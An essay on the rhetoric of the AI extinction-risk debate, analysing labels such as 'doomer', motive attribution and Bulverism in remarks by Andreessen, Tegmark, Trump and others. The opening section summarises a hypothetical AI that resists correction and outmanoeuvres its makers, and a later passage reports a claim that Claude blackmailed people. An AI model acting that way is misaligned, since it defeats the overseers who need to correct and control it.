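# Labels, sneering and deflection used by AI safety advocates against optimists

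## The two camps and how to tell an argument from an attack

The public debate about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has two main camps. Safety advocates argue that the technology poses a serious risk of catastrophe or human extinction, and that governments or companies should slow, regulate or stop its development. Optimists argue that AI will probably go well, or that slowing it does more harm than good. Much of the dispute concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Participants often sum up their position as p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

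Safety advocates complain that their opponents call them names, especially "doomer", instead of answering their arguments. Optimists likewise complain that safety advocates call them suicidal, greedy or unserious without addressing their arguments. To judge either complaint, readers need to know who is in each camp and how a forceful argument differs from a personal attack.

### Who the safety advocates and the optimists are

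*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways AI might end humanity. One is accident or misuse, such as a small group using AI to design a pathogen. The other, which dominates the literature, is an AI that pursues its own goals. The argument for this second route goes roughly as follows. People cannot state exactly what they want from an AI, so its goal will differ from the one they meant. Almost any goal gives an AI reason to gather resources and to stay switched on, because it achieves nothing once it is off (researchers call this instrumental convergence). An AI that can improve itself might quickly far surpass human abilities. When its makers notice the mistake and try to correct it, the AI resists, and by then it can outmanoeuvre them.

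People who accept this reasoning in some form still differ over how far to trust it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists prominent figures' guesses at the probability of doom. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google to speak freely about the danger, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano both put it at about 50%. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays shaped much of the safety movement, put it close to 100%. The remedies safety advocates want also vary, from little more than compulsory testing of the largest systems to preventing anyone from building superintelligence.

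Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited. The survey asked when humanity should build artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that does science better than the best human scientists. Answers could range from never to as fast as possible, and Field found little agreement even within a single profession. The experts' beliefs formed two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. But many experts did not fit neatly into either camp. 77% of respondents thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the sample must have held both opinions, assuming that everyone answered both questions.

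The optimists are at least as mixed. At one end are the accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible and often call their movement e/acc, short for effective accelerationism. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), published on the blog of the pseudonymous Beff Jezos, bases the movement on physics. It claims that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more energy, and that this tendency produced life, then intelligence, then markets. It also claims that regulators' models are too simple for such a complex system, so their interventions mostly slow it down. Critics of the movement have noticed the post's statement that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence.

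Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, two AI researchers, are optimistic for a different reason. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, cites their estimate of a 1% risk of extinction, which they call "a tail risk worth considering". They argue that developers can read all of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), adjust them directly, and repeat an experiment as often as they like, none of which anyone can do with a human brain. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton, reject the idea of superintelligence itself. They see AI as a technology like electricity, and Berkman Klein Center's *ai normal technology* (2025) quotes them as setting this view "in contrast to both utopian and dystopian visions". They are optimists mainly in the second sense, that heavy precautions do more harm than good. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews,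 points out that they object to safety laws they find too aggressive, such as the frontier AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, but not to laws on deepfakes or misinformation.

The people whom safety advocates criticise share a conclusion but little else. They include Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whom Prospect describes as an accelerationist; Nick Clegg, who spoke as Meta's president of global affairs; and Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute who calls the extinction claim "very unlikely and speculative". Pope did his work at a university. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* reports that in 2023 he won a $50,000 first prize from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, for an essay criticising one of the safety camp's favourite scenarios. A charge that fits an investor may not fit a professor, so a safety advocate who addresses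 "the optimists" as a single group will be wrong about some of them.

Some people fit neither camp. Timnit Gebru is a prominent critic of the preoccupation with extinction, but she is not an optimist, since she is concerned with the harm AI companies do now. The heads of the leading companies are also hard to place. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned p(doom) figures of about 10–25% in interviews and have continued to build AI.

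### The forms an attack can take

Suppose an engineer called Dunn, who holds shares in an AI company, publishes an essay arguing that AI will stay under human control because its makers can inspect and retrain it. He puts his p(doom) at 1%. A safety advocate could respond in many ways without answering his argument, and an optimist could use all of them on a safety advocate.

A label is a name for a person or group that carries a judgement they would not accept, such as "extinctionist" in "The extinctionist Dunn has a new essay out." Whether a word is a label depends on whom it describes. Field gives "accelerationist", along with "doomer", as an example of name-calling, but members of e/acc call themselves accelerationists, so the word is a label for Dunn but a plain description of e/acc members. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL to criticise a bundle of ideologies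 common in the AI world, from transhumanism to longtermism, but according to Prospect, Andreessen has cheerfully adopted it.

An abusive ad hominem goes further than a label because it accuses someone of a particular fault and rests a conclusion on it: "Dunn is a liar, so his essay is worthless." Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, reduces the form to a premise that the arguer is a person of bad character and a conclusion that nobody should accept his argument. A sneer, such as "Sleep well, everyone, Dunn has looked into it", expresses contempt and signals that the essay is beneath reply. It is harder to answer than open abuse because it contains no accusation that Dunn could deny. Sneers also appear in serious work. Byrnes takes up several of Pope and Belrose's arguments on their merits, but in the same post he writes that some other people think an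 AI catastrophe is impossible, and he replaces their argument with a placeholder for a "stupid reason that doesn't stand up to scrutiny".

Motive attribution explains someone's view by what he stands to gain instead of by his reasons, as in "Dunn thinks AI is safe because his shares depend on it." Logic textbooks usually class it as a circumstantial ad hominem, which they define, in the summary given in Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, as alleging that a position comes from self-interest or dogmatic bias. Walton uses "circumstantial" for a clash between what a person argues and how he lives, and in *Ad Hominem Arguments* he treats bias as a separate type. His usage is more convenient because the two charges need different evidence. "Dunn says AI is safe but has built himself a bunker, so forget the essay" is circumstantial in Walton's sense. Motive attribution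 doesn't require a clash, and it is easiest to use against a man whose words, conduct and investments all agree.

Walton's standard example of the circumstantial ad hominem is a parent who smokes and tells her child not to. If the child replies that her argument is therefore worthless, that is a fallacy, because her smoking doesn't change the medical evidence. Doubting her sincerity may be reasonable, though she may have an answer, for instance that nicotine is addictive and she has tried to stop. The heads of the AI companies invite the same doubt when they name a double-digit p(doom) and keep building AI. It is legitimate to point out that mismatch, but whether it shows insincerity depends on their explanation, and it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

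Tu quoque, Latin for "you too", also points out that someone's actions contradict their words, but does so to deflect a criticism. If Dunn objects that safety advocates insult him, one of them may reply, "Dunn complains about name-calling, yet he called us a cult last spring." Hitchcock defends this reply as long as it only obliges the critic to explain himself. It does not show that the criticism was wrong, since both sides may have behaved badly.

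C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian apologist, coined the word "Bulverism" for explaining why someone is wrong before showing that he is. Futility Closet (2023) reprints the passage, from a 1941 essay. Lewis imagines that he has worked out his accounts and believes he has a large balance at the bank. The only way to find out whether this is wishful thinking is to check the sum, not to study his psychology. If the sum is wrong, the psychological causes of the error become a fair subject. The modern method, he complains, assumes the error and goes straight to the causes. He named it after an invented character, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his mother answer his father's claim about triangles with "Oh you say that because you are a man". A commenter on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes a later line from the essay, in which the Bulverist believes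 that "the other man has causes and not reasons".

A Bulverist can explain an opponent's supposed error by any cause, even one that doesn't discredit the opponent: "Engineers like to feel in charge, and that is how Dunn came to miss the danger." Motive attribution, by contrast, always names something the opponent gains, and it can be proper after a refutation. Bulverism is objectionable because it explains the error before showing that there is one. The temptation is strong when each side finds its own view obvious, and Narayanan and Kapoor observe in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that contradictory worldviews can "each seem tautological to those who subscribe to them". Bulverists can also use real findings. In Field's survey, the least worried experts were also the least familiar with the concepts of AI safety, and a safety advocate could attribute their optimism to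 ignorance without answering their arguments. But the most worried experts were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning, so an optimist could dismiss them in the same way. Neither correlation shows which side is right.

Poisoning the well is an attack made in advance: "Before you read Dunn, remember that people like him will say anything to keep the money coming." Walton (2006), in *Poisoning the Well*, analyses it as a tactic to silence an opponent by taking away her ability to put arguments forward. Scientific American's example is someone who brings up Tom Cruise's Scientology before the audience has formed an opinion of his new film. The content may be identical to that of an ordinary ad hominem, but the warning comes earlier and discredits everything Dunn might say later as well as what he has already said.

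Deflection leaves an objection unanswered while appearing to deal with it, as in "Dunn's essay is a reminder of how badly we need a serious conversation about trust." Unlike a sneer, it can be courteous. A joke can also deflect. Hitchcock retells a 1970 exchange in the Canadian parliament, where the prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, claimed that a government plane would have to refuel in mid-ocean. A member named Hees, who had bought the plane for the government, corrected him, and Trudeau replied that it would not need to stop if Hees came along and breathed into the tank. The insinuation about drink was not meant to prove anything, but it spared Trudeau from admitting that Hees was right. Openly declining to answer is different from deflection because readers can see which question remains unanswered. Byrnes, for example, says that he has no firm view on AI trained like today's language models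 and leaves that debate to others.

Tone policing is a deflection that uses an opponent's manner as an excuse not to answer their argument, as in "I would discuss Dunn's argument if he were less smug about it." Someone who complains about manner but also answers the argument isn't deflecting. Optimists who object to hostile language can use this deflection as easily as anyone. If an optimist's only response to a careful argument for extinction risk is "stop calling us suicidal," the complaint is fair but doesn't answer the argument.

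### When the speaker matters

Personal facts can still be relevant. Walton thinks the name "abusive" is misleading because it suggests that attacks on character are always fallacious, whereas a lawyer who attacks a witness's credibility in cross-examination is often doing what the court needs. For a character attack, he proposes asking how good the evidence for the attack is, whether character matters in this kind of discussion, and whether the conclusion is that the argument fails or only that the speaker's word should count for less.

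Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, explains why the second question has different answers in different cases. In his example, a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons. A listener would be sensible to give the geologist's claim a 90% probability and the boy's 10%. If both then present full and equally good technical cases, and the references check out, the geologist keeps at most a minor advantage with a listener who can follow the arguments.

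The probability behind this is simple. Suppose that a sprinkler runs during a tenth of the night, and that while it runs the pavement is slippery with a probability of 90%. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that it is night and that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, the same as if she knew about the sprinkler alone. The hour mattered only as a clue to the sprinkler, and with the sprinkler in view it adds nothing. Yudkowsky holds that an expert's opinion is a clue of the same kind. The truth of a claim gives rise to evidence and arguments, and these lead experts to believe it. Once a listener has the arguments themselves,

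P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

The equation applies to reasons for distrusting a speaker as well as reasons for trusting one. If Dunn has stated his argument and a reader can check it, his shares should change that reader's estimate no more than a professorship would.

Yudkowsky says the rule has limits. Experts are more likely to know of counter-evidence that the argument left out, and some steps rest on judgement that takes decades to acquire, so authority always carries some weight. In a comment under the essay, he gives global warming as a case where the rule fails in practice, because so many observations bear on it that a layman who tries to weigh them alone will do worse than one who works out whom to trust. Parts of the AI debate are like that. If Dunn writes that developers can inspect a model's weights, a reader can look up whether they can and whether it helps.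 If he writes that his company's unpublished tests found nothing alarming, the reader has only his word, and then his shares matter, though how much depends on how freely he could have reported the opposite. A p(doom) given without reasons, from either camp, is also testimony, because the reader can assess only the person who gave it.

Risto Uuk, a co-author of the Swoboda paper already cited, is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and the paper criticises arguments against taking extinction seriously. A suspicious reader can check its objections without settling how far that affiliation influenced them. The paper breaks each argument into numbered premises and objects to them one at a time. For example, it finds no evidence that talk of extinction causes investment in AI, and anyone who knows of such evidence can produce it.

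When a speaker offers no argument, the speaker's standing may be the only issue. Hitchcock discusses a letter to a Canadian newspaper about Brigitte Bardot, who had appealed for an end to the seal hunt. The writer, from the fur trade, listed her French convictions for inciting hatred and asked whether she was fit to teach compassion. Hitchcock considers this question relevant because press reports attributed no reasons to Bardot and her fame was what drew attention to the appeal.

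He also maintains that the ad hominem fallacy does not exist. A fallacy is a mistake in reasoning, and most personal attacks are not reasoning, because the speaker dismisses the view and then adds the insult. This position is stricter than Walton's. Trudeau's joke contained no logical error, but Hees still did not get his answer, so the label "fallacy" is not much use for judging a public quarrel.

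### Four tests

Four questions about a remark do more of the work.

The first test is whether a remark describes what someone did or what they are like. "Dunn released the model before the safety review finished" describes an event and its timing, both of which Dunn can dispute. "Dunn is reckless" contains nothing that specific to dispute unless it comes with a list of such events.

The second test is whether the remark accurately describes what the target believes. A commenter under the LessWrong post *based beff jezos and the accelerationists* calls it a smear to say that e/acc supporters accept an AI that kills everyone, because Beff Jezos says he does not expect that outcome and would consider a world with less consciousness worse. By this test, the commenter is right. But it would be accurate to say that e/acc does not insist that future intelligence be biologically human, since this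 is in its own statement of principles.

The third question is whether the remark accompanies a reply or replaces one. Hitchcock reports that the textbook authors Johnson and Blair define the fallacy as attacking the arguer while ignoring the position. The answer can depend on where one looks, because a post may contain only the jibe even though its writer has answered the argument at length elsewhere.

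The fourth test is whether the speaker would accept the same remark from the other side. A safety advocate who attributes an investor's opinion to his financial interests should be ready to hear a campaigner's alarm attributed to her grants.

Some failures are more serious than others, so the tests can't be added up into a score. A remark can fail the first and still be fair comment if there is good evidence for what it says about someone's character. Failing the second is worse because the remark misreports what someone thinks, and a remark that fails the third leaves an argument unanswered.

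The sentence "Dunn would gamble your children's lives to be first" fails the first test because it describes a disposition. The act behind it might be a decision to begin training early, but the speaker does not mention one. On Dunn's own beliefs, the sentence is half true. "Gamble" is a harsh but recognisable word for accepting a 1% risk, which he does, but he would deny that his motive is to be first. Whether the sentence replaces a reply depends on its surroundings. It might close an article that shows retraining failed in several cases, or it might be the entire post. For the fourth test, the mirror image would be "Safety advocates would let your children die of cancer to feel important," and few safety advocates would find that acceptable.

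The speaker could have written instead: "Dunn puts the chance of extinction at 1% and wants to press on. One per cent of eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths, and he has not said what gain would justify that." This is no gentler, but it objects to Dunn's argument, using his published position and his own figure. An optimist could likewise ask what gain would justify making patients wait longer for new medicines during a pause.

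## What safety advocates object to in the optimists' rhetoric

Safety advocates have said, mostly in complaints, what they think opponents can fairly say about them. The same standard applies to what they say about optimists. Much of the language they object to comes from Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), invests in AI companies.

### Andreessen's two essays

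In *Why AI Will Save the World* (6 June 2023), Andreessen mostly argues that AI will give every child a patient tutor, speed up science and raise wages. But he also describes the public debate as "shot through with hysterical fear and paranoia", and he sorts the people who want regulation into Baptists and Bootleggers, after the supporters of Prohibition. Baptists sincerely believe that disaster is coming, while Bootleggers stand to make money from the rules. By Bootleggers he means chief executives who would like regulation to keep out start-ups and open-source rivals, but he then stretches the term, writing that anyone paid a salary or grant "to foster AI panic" by a university, think tank, activist group or media outlet is "probably a Bootlegger".

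Andreessen's claim that Bootleggers tend to win even when the Baptists are right deserves an answer, because it predicts how regulation turns out. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers wanted it to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", and he says the same banks are now much larger. Anyone can check that, and ask whether compulsory testing of AI models would go the same way. His remark about salaries, however, attributes motives, and it would discredit nearly everyone who studies the subject for a living. Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who annotated Andreessen's essay, followed the link behind the word "universities" and reports that it leads to a project by researchers already employed at Stanford, who found many benefits in AI and some causes for concern.

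Andreessen concedes that it isn't enough to "impugn their motives" and promises to consider the arguments on their merits. He calls the idea that AI might decide to kill people a category error, arguing that AI is mathematics and code, that evolution never trained it to fight for survival, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also calls the fear of extinction unscientific and asks what observation would refute it. Then he returns to motives, which he says he would "normally not do". He suggests that some of the people building AI confess guilt as a way of boasting about how important their work is. He writes that AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers, and their statements should be processed appropriately". He calls the movement as a whole an apocalypse cult, and tries to prove it by copying Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and inserting AI terms in square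 brackets.

Jacobs thinks there is no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone, but he still objects that shouting about cults doesn't answer the question Andreessen set himself. He overstates the point when he adds that Andreessen "just called names", because Andreessen also argues that it is a category error to fear this from something that isn't alive. That argument is weak, because the usual case for extinction requires a system that pursues a goal, and a chess program does that without being alive. Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis is stronger, and his insults don't excuse safety advocates from meeting it. Jacobs also makes the sort of remark he objects to, calling the essay a "con" and asking whether readers want "this kind of person" among their AI overlords.

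Andreessen is also careless about who believes what. He writes that the Baptists' demands range from a ban on AI development to air strikes on data centres and nuclear war, and that their position "is already calling for physical violence". For the air strikes, he links to a Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had proposed them as a way for states to enforce an international ban. Jacobs points out that Yudkowsky is about as atypical as an AI critic can be.

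The section on opponents in Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October 2023, begins "We have enemies", then adds that they "are not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He lists the names under which, he says, a "demoralization campaign" has run for six decades "against technology and against life". "Existential risk" comes first, ahead of sustainability, tech ethics and "risk management". Safety advocates would have had less to object to if he had kept to ideas, but he soon describes the enemy as an expert worldview that is "delusional, unelected, and unaccountable", and only people can be unelected. He also commits Bulverism, which means explaining why people are wrong before showing that they are, when he says that those captured by the bad ideas suffer from "ressentiment", a mixture of resentment, bitterness and rage.

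Marc Andreessen's sentence "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives" contains the optimists' most serious argument. If AI would cure diseases, people would die because of a delay, and supporters of a pause have to count those deaths. His next sentence calls them "a form of murder". But murder requires an intention to kill, and someone who asks for a pause intends to prevent deaths. She may be wrong about how many lives a pause would save, which would make it a terrible mistake but not murder. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his passage on medicine and says he would have made "a powerful argument" had he stopped there instead of adding the list of enemies.

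Fortune (2023) described both of Marc Andreessen's essays as "largely concerned with bashing Andreessen's ideological opponents", which is unfair to the long passages on wages and prices. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, called himself a techno-optimist too, but one who thinks people have to work for a good future and cannot just declare it inevitable. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Andreessen earlier that year, published counterarguments, and Andreessen blocked him on Twitter, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, although he had declared his belief in "free discourse" in the manifesto.

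### Grift, treason and marketing

Andreessen continued the theme of profit on 1 May 2026, when he shared a New York Post story headlined "Inside the well-funded AI doom machine — and who is benefiting from it" with the comment "Concerning." (Andreessen, 2026). Later that month he made a different charge on his firm's podcast. According to a summary, *Marc Andreessen on Builder Culture in the Age of AI* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic had traced blackmail by its model Claude to doomer writing in the training data, and he blamed the writers. Researchers can test this causal claim by changing a model's training data. If it holds, safety advocates have reason to think about what they publish. The claim also fits poorly with the comparison of AI to a toaster, since a toaster's behavior doesn't depend on what people write about it.

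In November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, Andreessen reposted a thread in which the entrepreneur Matt Parlmer told "Doomer people" that everyone was now ready to bounce them out of "polite sane person company". Fortune (2023) also quotes the reply from Beff Jezos: "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." On this view, safety advocates had joined OpenAI to take it over, and their arguments were a cover story that needed no answer.

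President Donald Trump made a similar accusation. On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a public letter that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed, and put the probability above 10% within ten years. Six days after the letter, Trump posted, "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers". He wrote that only China was happy about it and ended with "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers, BEWARE!" RedState's *Trump* (2026) quotes the post, along with his jab at Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for acting like a "perfect little angel".

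"Traitors" is a harsher word from a president than from a blogger. In the same post, Trump reminded AI companies of the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power", and an employee thinking of following Coxon could reasonably take "Leakers" to mean her.

That afternoon Trump added that AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax, in one of the posts behind the headline of Stan (2026), *“I am the Hoax Buster,” Trump says of AI safety fears*. As a reason, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Andreessen had already argued that they call for it because it protects them from competition. Both men distrust the executives, but they disagree about whether regulation would ruin or enrich them. They could both be right about different rules, but neither account of the executives' motives helps anyone estimate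 the danger.

The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* answered in kind, citing financial disclosures that show Trump spent millions of dollars on shares in Oracle, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies with AI projects. These named purchases are better evidence than anything Andreessen offered about grants. But most of the article concerns Trump's wealth and his distance from ordinary Americans, and it does little to show that the warnings are true.

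Coxon also wrote in his letter, "This is not a marketing stunt." He was answering critics who hold that the extinction story serves the AI industry, because a product that could end the world sounds worth funding and because frightened governments write rules that only large companies can afford to follow. David George, an a16z partner, has similarly called forecasts of mass unemployment "unhelpful marketing" in an essay reported by Fortune (2026). Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for the supposed effect on investment. Hubinger's post is also hard to read as an advertisement. He may be wrong, but he showed his sincerity by saying in it that the field has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and that Anthropic is not clearly on track to find one.

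In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) recounts the history of the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writings, and finds abusive experiments, race science and a fondness for autocracy. He raises this now because the community's alumni are "asking for public trust on AI". Their record is relevant where they do ask for trust. Coxon's report of what his colleagues believe is testimony, and a reader may ask how reliable such witnesses have been, although a community's failings are poor evidence about any one member. This history does not affect the argument that an AI with the wrong goal would resist correction.

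### The dispute over "doomer"

Safety advocates have discussed "doomer" more than any other label. *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an explainer, lists three meanings. A doomer may think extinction is plausible enough to justify some sacrifice to prevent it, as many researchers and the heads of AI laboratories do. A doomer may think it highly probable, as Yudkowsky does. Or a doomer may think it inevitable and not worth resisting, an attitude that is common in arguments about climate change but rare in those about AI. The word covers both Amodei, who builds the technology, and Yudkowsky, who wants to stop it. It also conflates people's forecasts with the policies they favor, since someone who puts the risk at 5% may want a ban and someone who puts it at 30% may want development to continue.

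Ruby, a LessWrong writer, gives practical reasons to avoid the word "doomer" in *Some reasons to not say doomer*. Ruby thinks writers should say what they mean, for example "people who think AI is worth worrying about". Ruby considers the longer phrase usefully inconvenient because it puts "a tax on talking about people" when the subject should be evidence. For writers who need a short label, Ruby suggests "AI Pessimist" for a person who expects a bad outcome and "AI concerned" for one who thinks it could be bad enough to worry about. Ruby offers these as reasons to consider and does not tell everyone to follow them.

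Some people have turned the word "doomer" into campaign material. Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, trace an X account named "Doomers are dumb", which appeared ten days after Build American AI, a group tied to a pro-AI political fund, filed its founding papers. The account posted ordinary jokes until October, around the time the group began campaigning in public. Then it started attacking a self-described AI sceptic called "Jonathan Doomer", who had begun posting about AI the same day. The timing suggests that somebody may have staged both sides of the quarrel.

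People who say "doomer" in good faith can fairly answer Ruby that writers need a short name for a group they mention often, and that a movement that settles on no name for itself will get one from others. Safety advocates have tried several names. "AI safety" now covers much besides extinction, so some of those who fear extinction proposed "AI notkilleveryoneism". Even Andreessen granted that this was "at least clear", but few took it up. Their opponents didn't introduce the word "doom" either. Safety advocates ask one another for their p(doom), a habit that King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, wants them to drop, partly because the figure may refer to the next ten years or the next two hundred. The founders of the AI company Mechanize find that the movement has no agreed statement of its case either. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say they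 want to engage with their critics but find "no single text that unifies the AI safety community".

Calling someone a "doomer" is hard to excuse as shorthand for a group when the target is one person who has explained her view in a sentence. A lack of better names also doesn't explain the phrase "paid to be doomers". Safety advocates have trouble with labels too. Some in Berkeley have spoken of "AI risk deniers", apparently without malice, but the echo of "climate deniers" implies that the evidence about superintelligence is as settled as the evidence about climate change, and it isn't.

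### What the complaints commit safety advocates to

The complaints imply four rules, each of which binds the people who complained.

1. Describe the view, in terms its holder would recognise. An advocate who objects to "doomer" should not write "denier" for someone who puts extinction at 1%.

2. Answer the argument before mentioning the money. If a grant does not refute a researcher, shares do not refute an investor. They become relevant when the investor asks readers to take his word for something.

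3. Do not treat a disputed forecast as a crime. If a pause that delays new medicines is not murder, because its supporters expect it to save lives, then building AI is not murder when its makers expect the same. The rule gives less shelter to an executive who accepts a 20% chance of catastrophe and carries on, since he doesn't dispute the forecast.

4. Do not make a whole camp answer for its most extreme member. Most safety advocates never asked for air strikes, and most optimists never said that they had no allegiance to biological life.

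## Calling AI developers and optimists suicidal or evil

Some safety advocates say that the people who build advanced AI are recklessly risking death, and a few call them evil. These charges are more serious than "doomer" and require different evidence depending on the target. A critic who calls a policy suicidal only has to show what it would lead to. One who says a company is gambling with people's lives must also show what its managers know about the danger. Calling someone evil requires knowing what that person thinks and intends, and probably more about their life than their job.

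### "Suicide race" and Russian roulette

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The physicist Max Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, replied for the Future of Life Institute, which he heads, that "An AGI race is a suicide race." He reasoned that a system better than humans at general thinking would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself very quickly. He argued that nobody knows how to control such a system and that a race leaves no time to find out. Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI* (2024) quotes him as saying that "whoever gets AGI first is going to lose control". In July 2026 he responded similarly to President Trump's remark that whoever wins with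 AI is going to win, saying in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* (2026) that the first to build superintelligence "will lose and take the rest of the world with them".

"Suicide race" is a vivid way of saying that the race would be fatal for whoever enters it, and it doesn't imply that anyone wants to die. Tegmark told Davies (2024), reporting for Euronews, that losing control of AGI would be like walking off a cliff, which people can do by accident. He also attributes to the report a "false hope" that AGI will give its creator power, and people with that hope are mistaken, not suicidal. "Suicide race" is only as accurate as the claim that nobody could control AGI. Tegmark overstates the support for that claim when he writes that the world's leading AI experts agree on it, since many experts in Field's survey saw AI as a controllable tool.

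The accusations elsewhere in Tegmark's statement are harder to defend. He says that AGI's advocates "disingenuously dangle" benefits such as less disease and poverty, and that the commission's report commits "scientific fraud" by suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable. Fraud means saying what you know to be false, but in the same paragraph he points to technical confusions in the report and its apparent lack of input from AI experts, which are evidence of ignorance rather than fraud.

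He had been using the line since 2023, when a reader of Madhav's summary of his remarks described "this isn't an arms race, it's a suicide race" as "pretty compelling". In September 2026 an opinion piece in Common Dreams (2026) used it against the Trump administration, which had likened its own AI programme to the Manhattan Project, though the target was still a policy.

Comparisons with Russian roulette shift more easily between targets. Roman Yampolskiy and Hunt argued in Nautilus magazine in 2023 that building superintelligence is riskier than Russian roulette, because controlling a self-improving AI is impossible. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and the author of a leading AI textbook, said at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that it was "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". *Big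 Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that Russell also believes the head of every major AI company "wants to disarm". He says none can do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. Russell chiefly blamed governments, but the headline mentions only executives.

Russian roulette with one round in a six-chambered revolver kills about 17% of the time. That is within the 10–25% range that heads of AI companies have given in interviews, so the odds do not exaggerate their own estimates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced many readers to the danger, objects that a roulette player can put the gun down and be safe, but humanity is not safe without superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive is on course to die within decades. Bostrom (2026),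 in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. She may die during the operation, but she has only months to live without it.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have influenced him most, but replies that Bostrom's paper contains "not a word about consent". He doesn't demand that everyone on Earth agree, which would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should. A heart patient decides for herself whether to have surgery, so people who compare AI development to surgery take consent for granted. The Common Dreams article compares it to boarding an aeroplane whose manufacturer puts the chance of disaster at 10–20%, but an air passenger can refuse to board. People who compare it to roulette take for granted that doing nothing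 is safe.

### Gambling with other people's lives

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he directed his criticism at companies. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, accusing them of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that he did not call the companies' safety work fake, but inadequate to the pressure it operates under. A company can answer that criticism with evidence, such as a release that its safety staff held back.

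"Gambling" is a fair word for someone who admits the odds and stakes lives that are not his own. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, made while he was leading alignment science at Anthropic, largely justifies it. But the word leaves out what the gambler hopes to win, which is central to most optimists' case. Cal Newport went much further in the title of his response to Coxon and Hubinger, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Hubinger had made a frightened forecast, whereas a threat is a statement of what the speaker means to do, or will do unless he gets his way.

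Other critics condemned the situation without attacking the people involved. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote, "This situation is insane and must not be allowed to continue." It also quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who said it was "irresponsible for society" to let the companies keep making their products more advanced.

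### Why a sincere optimist is not suicidal

"Suicidal" means something different when it describes people. Few advocates write out the argument behind it. Roughly, they reason that building superintelligence will probably kill everyone, and that the builders know this but build it anyway, so they are choosing to die and to take everyone else with them.

Optimists dispute that superintelligence will probably kill everyone, but even if it will, the argument that they are suicidal or evil fails, because a sincere optimist doesn't know it. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of extinction at 1%, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of superintelligence altogether. If they are wrong, they are helping to bring about a disaster without choosing to, because what a person chooses depends on what he believes he is doing. An advocate who finds the danger obvious can easily forget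 this, because she can't picture someone who looks at the same facts and isn't alarmed.

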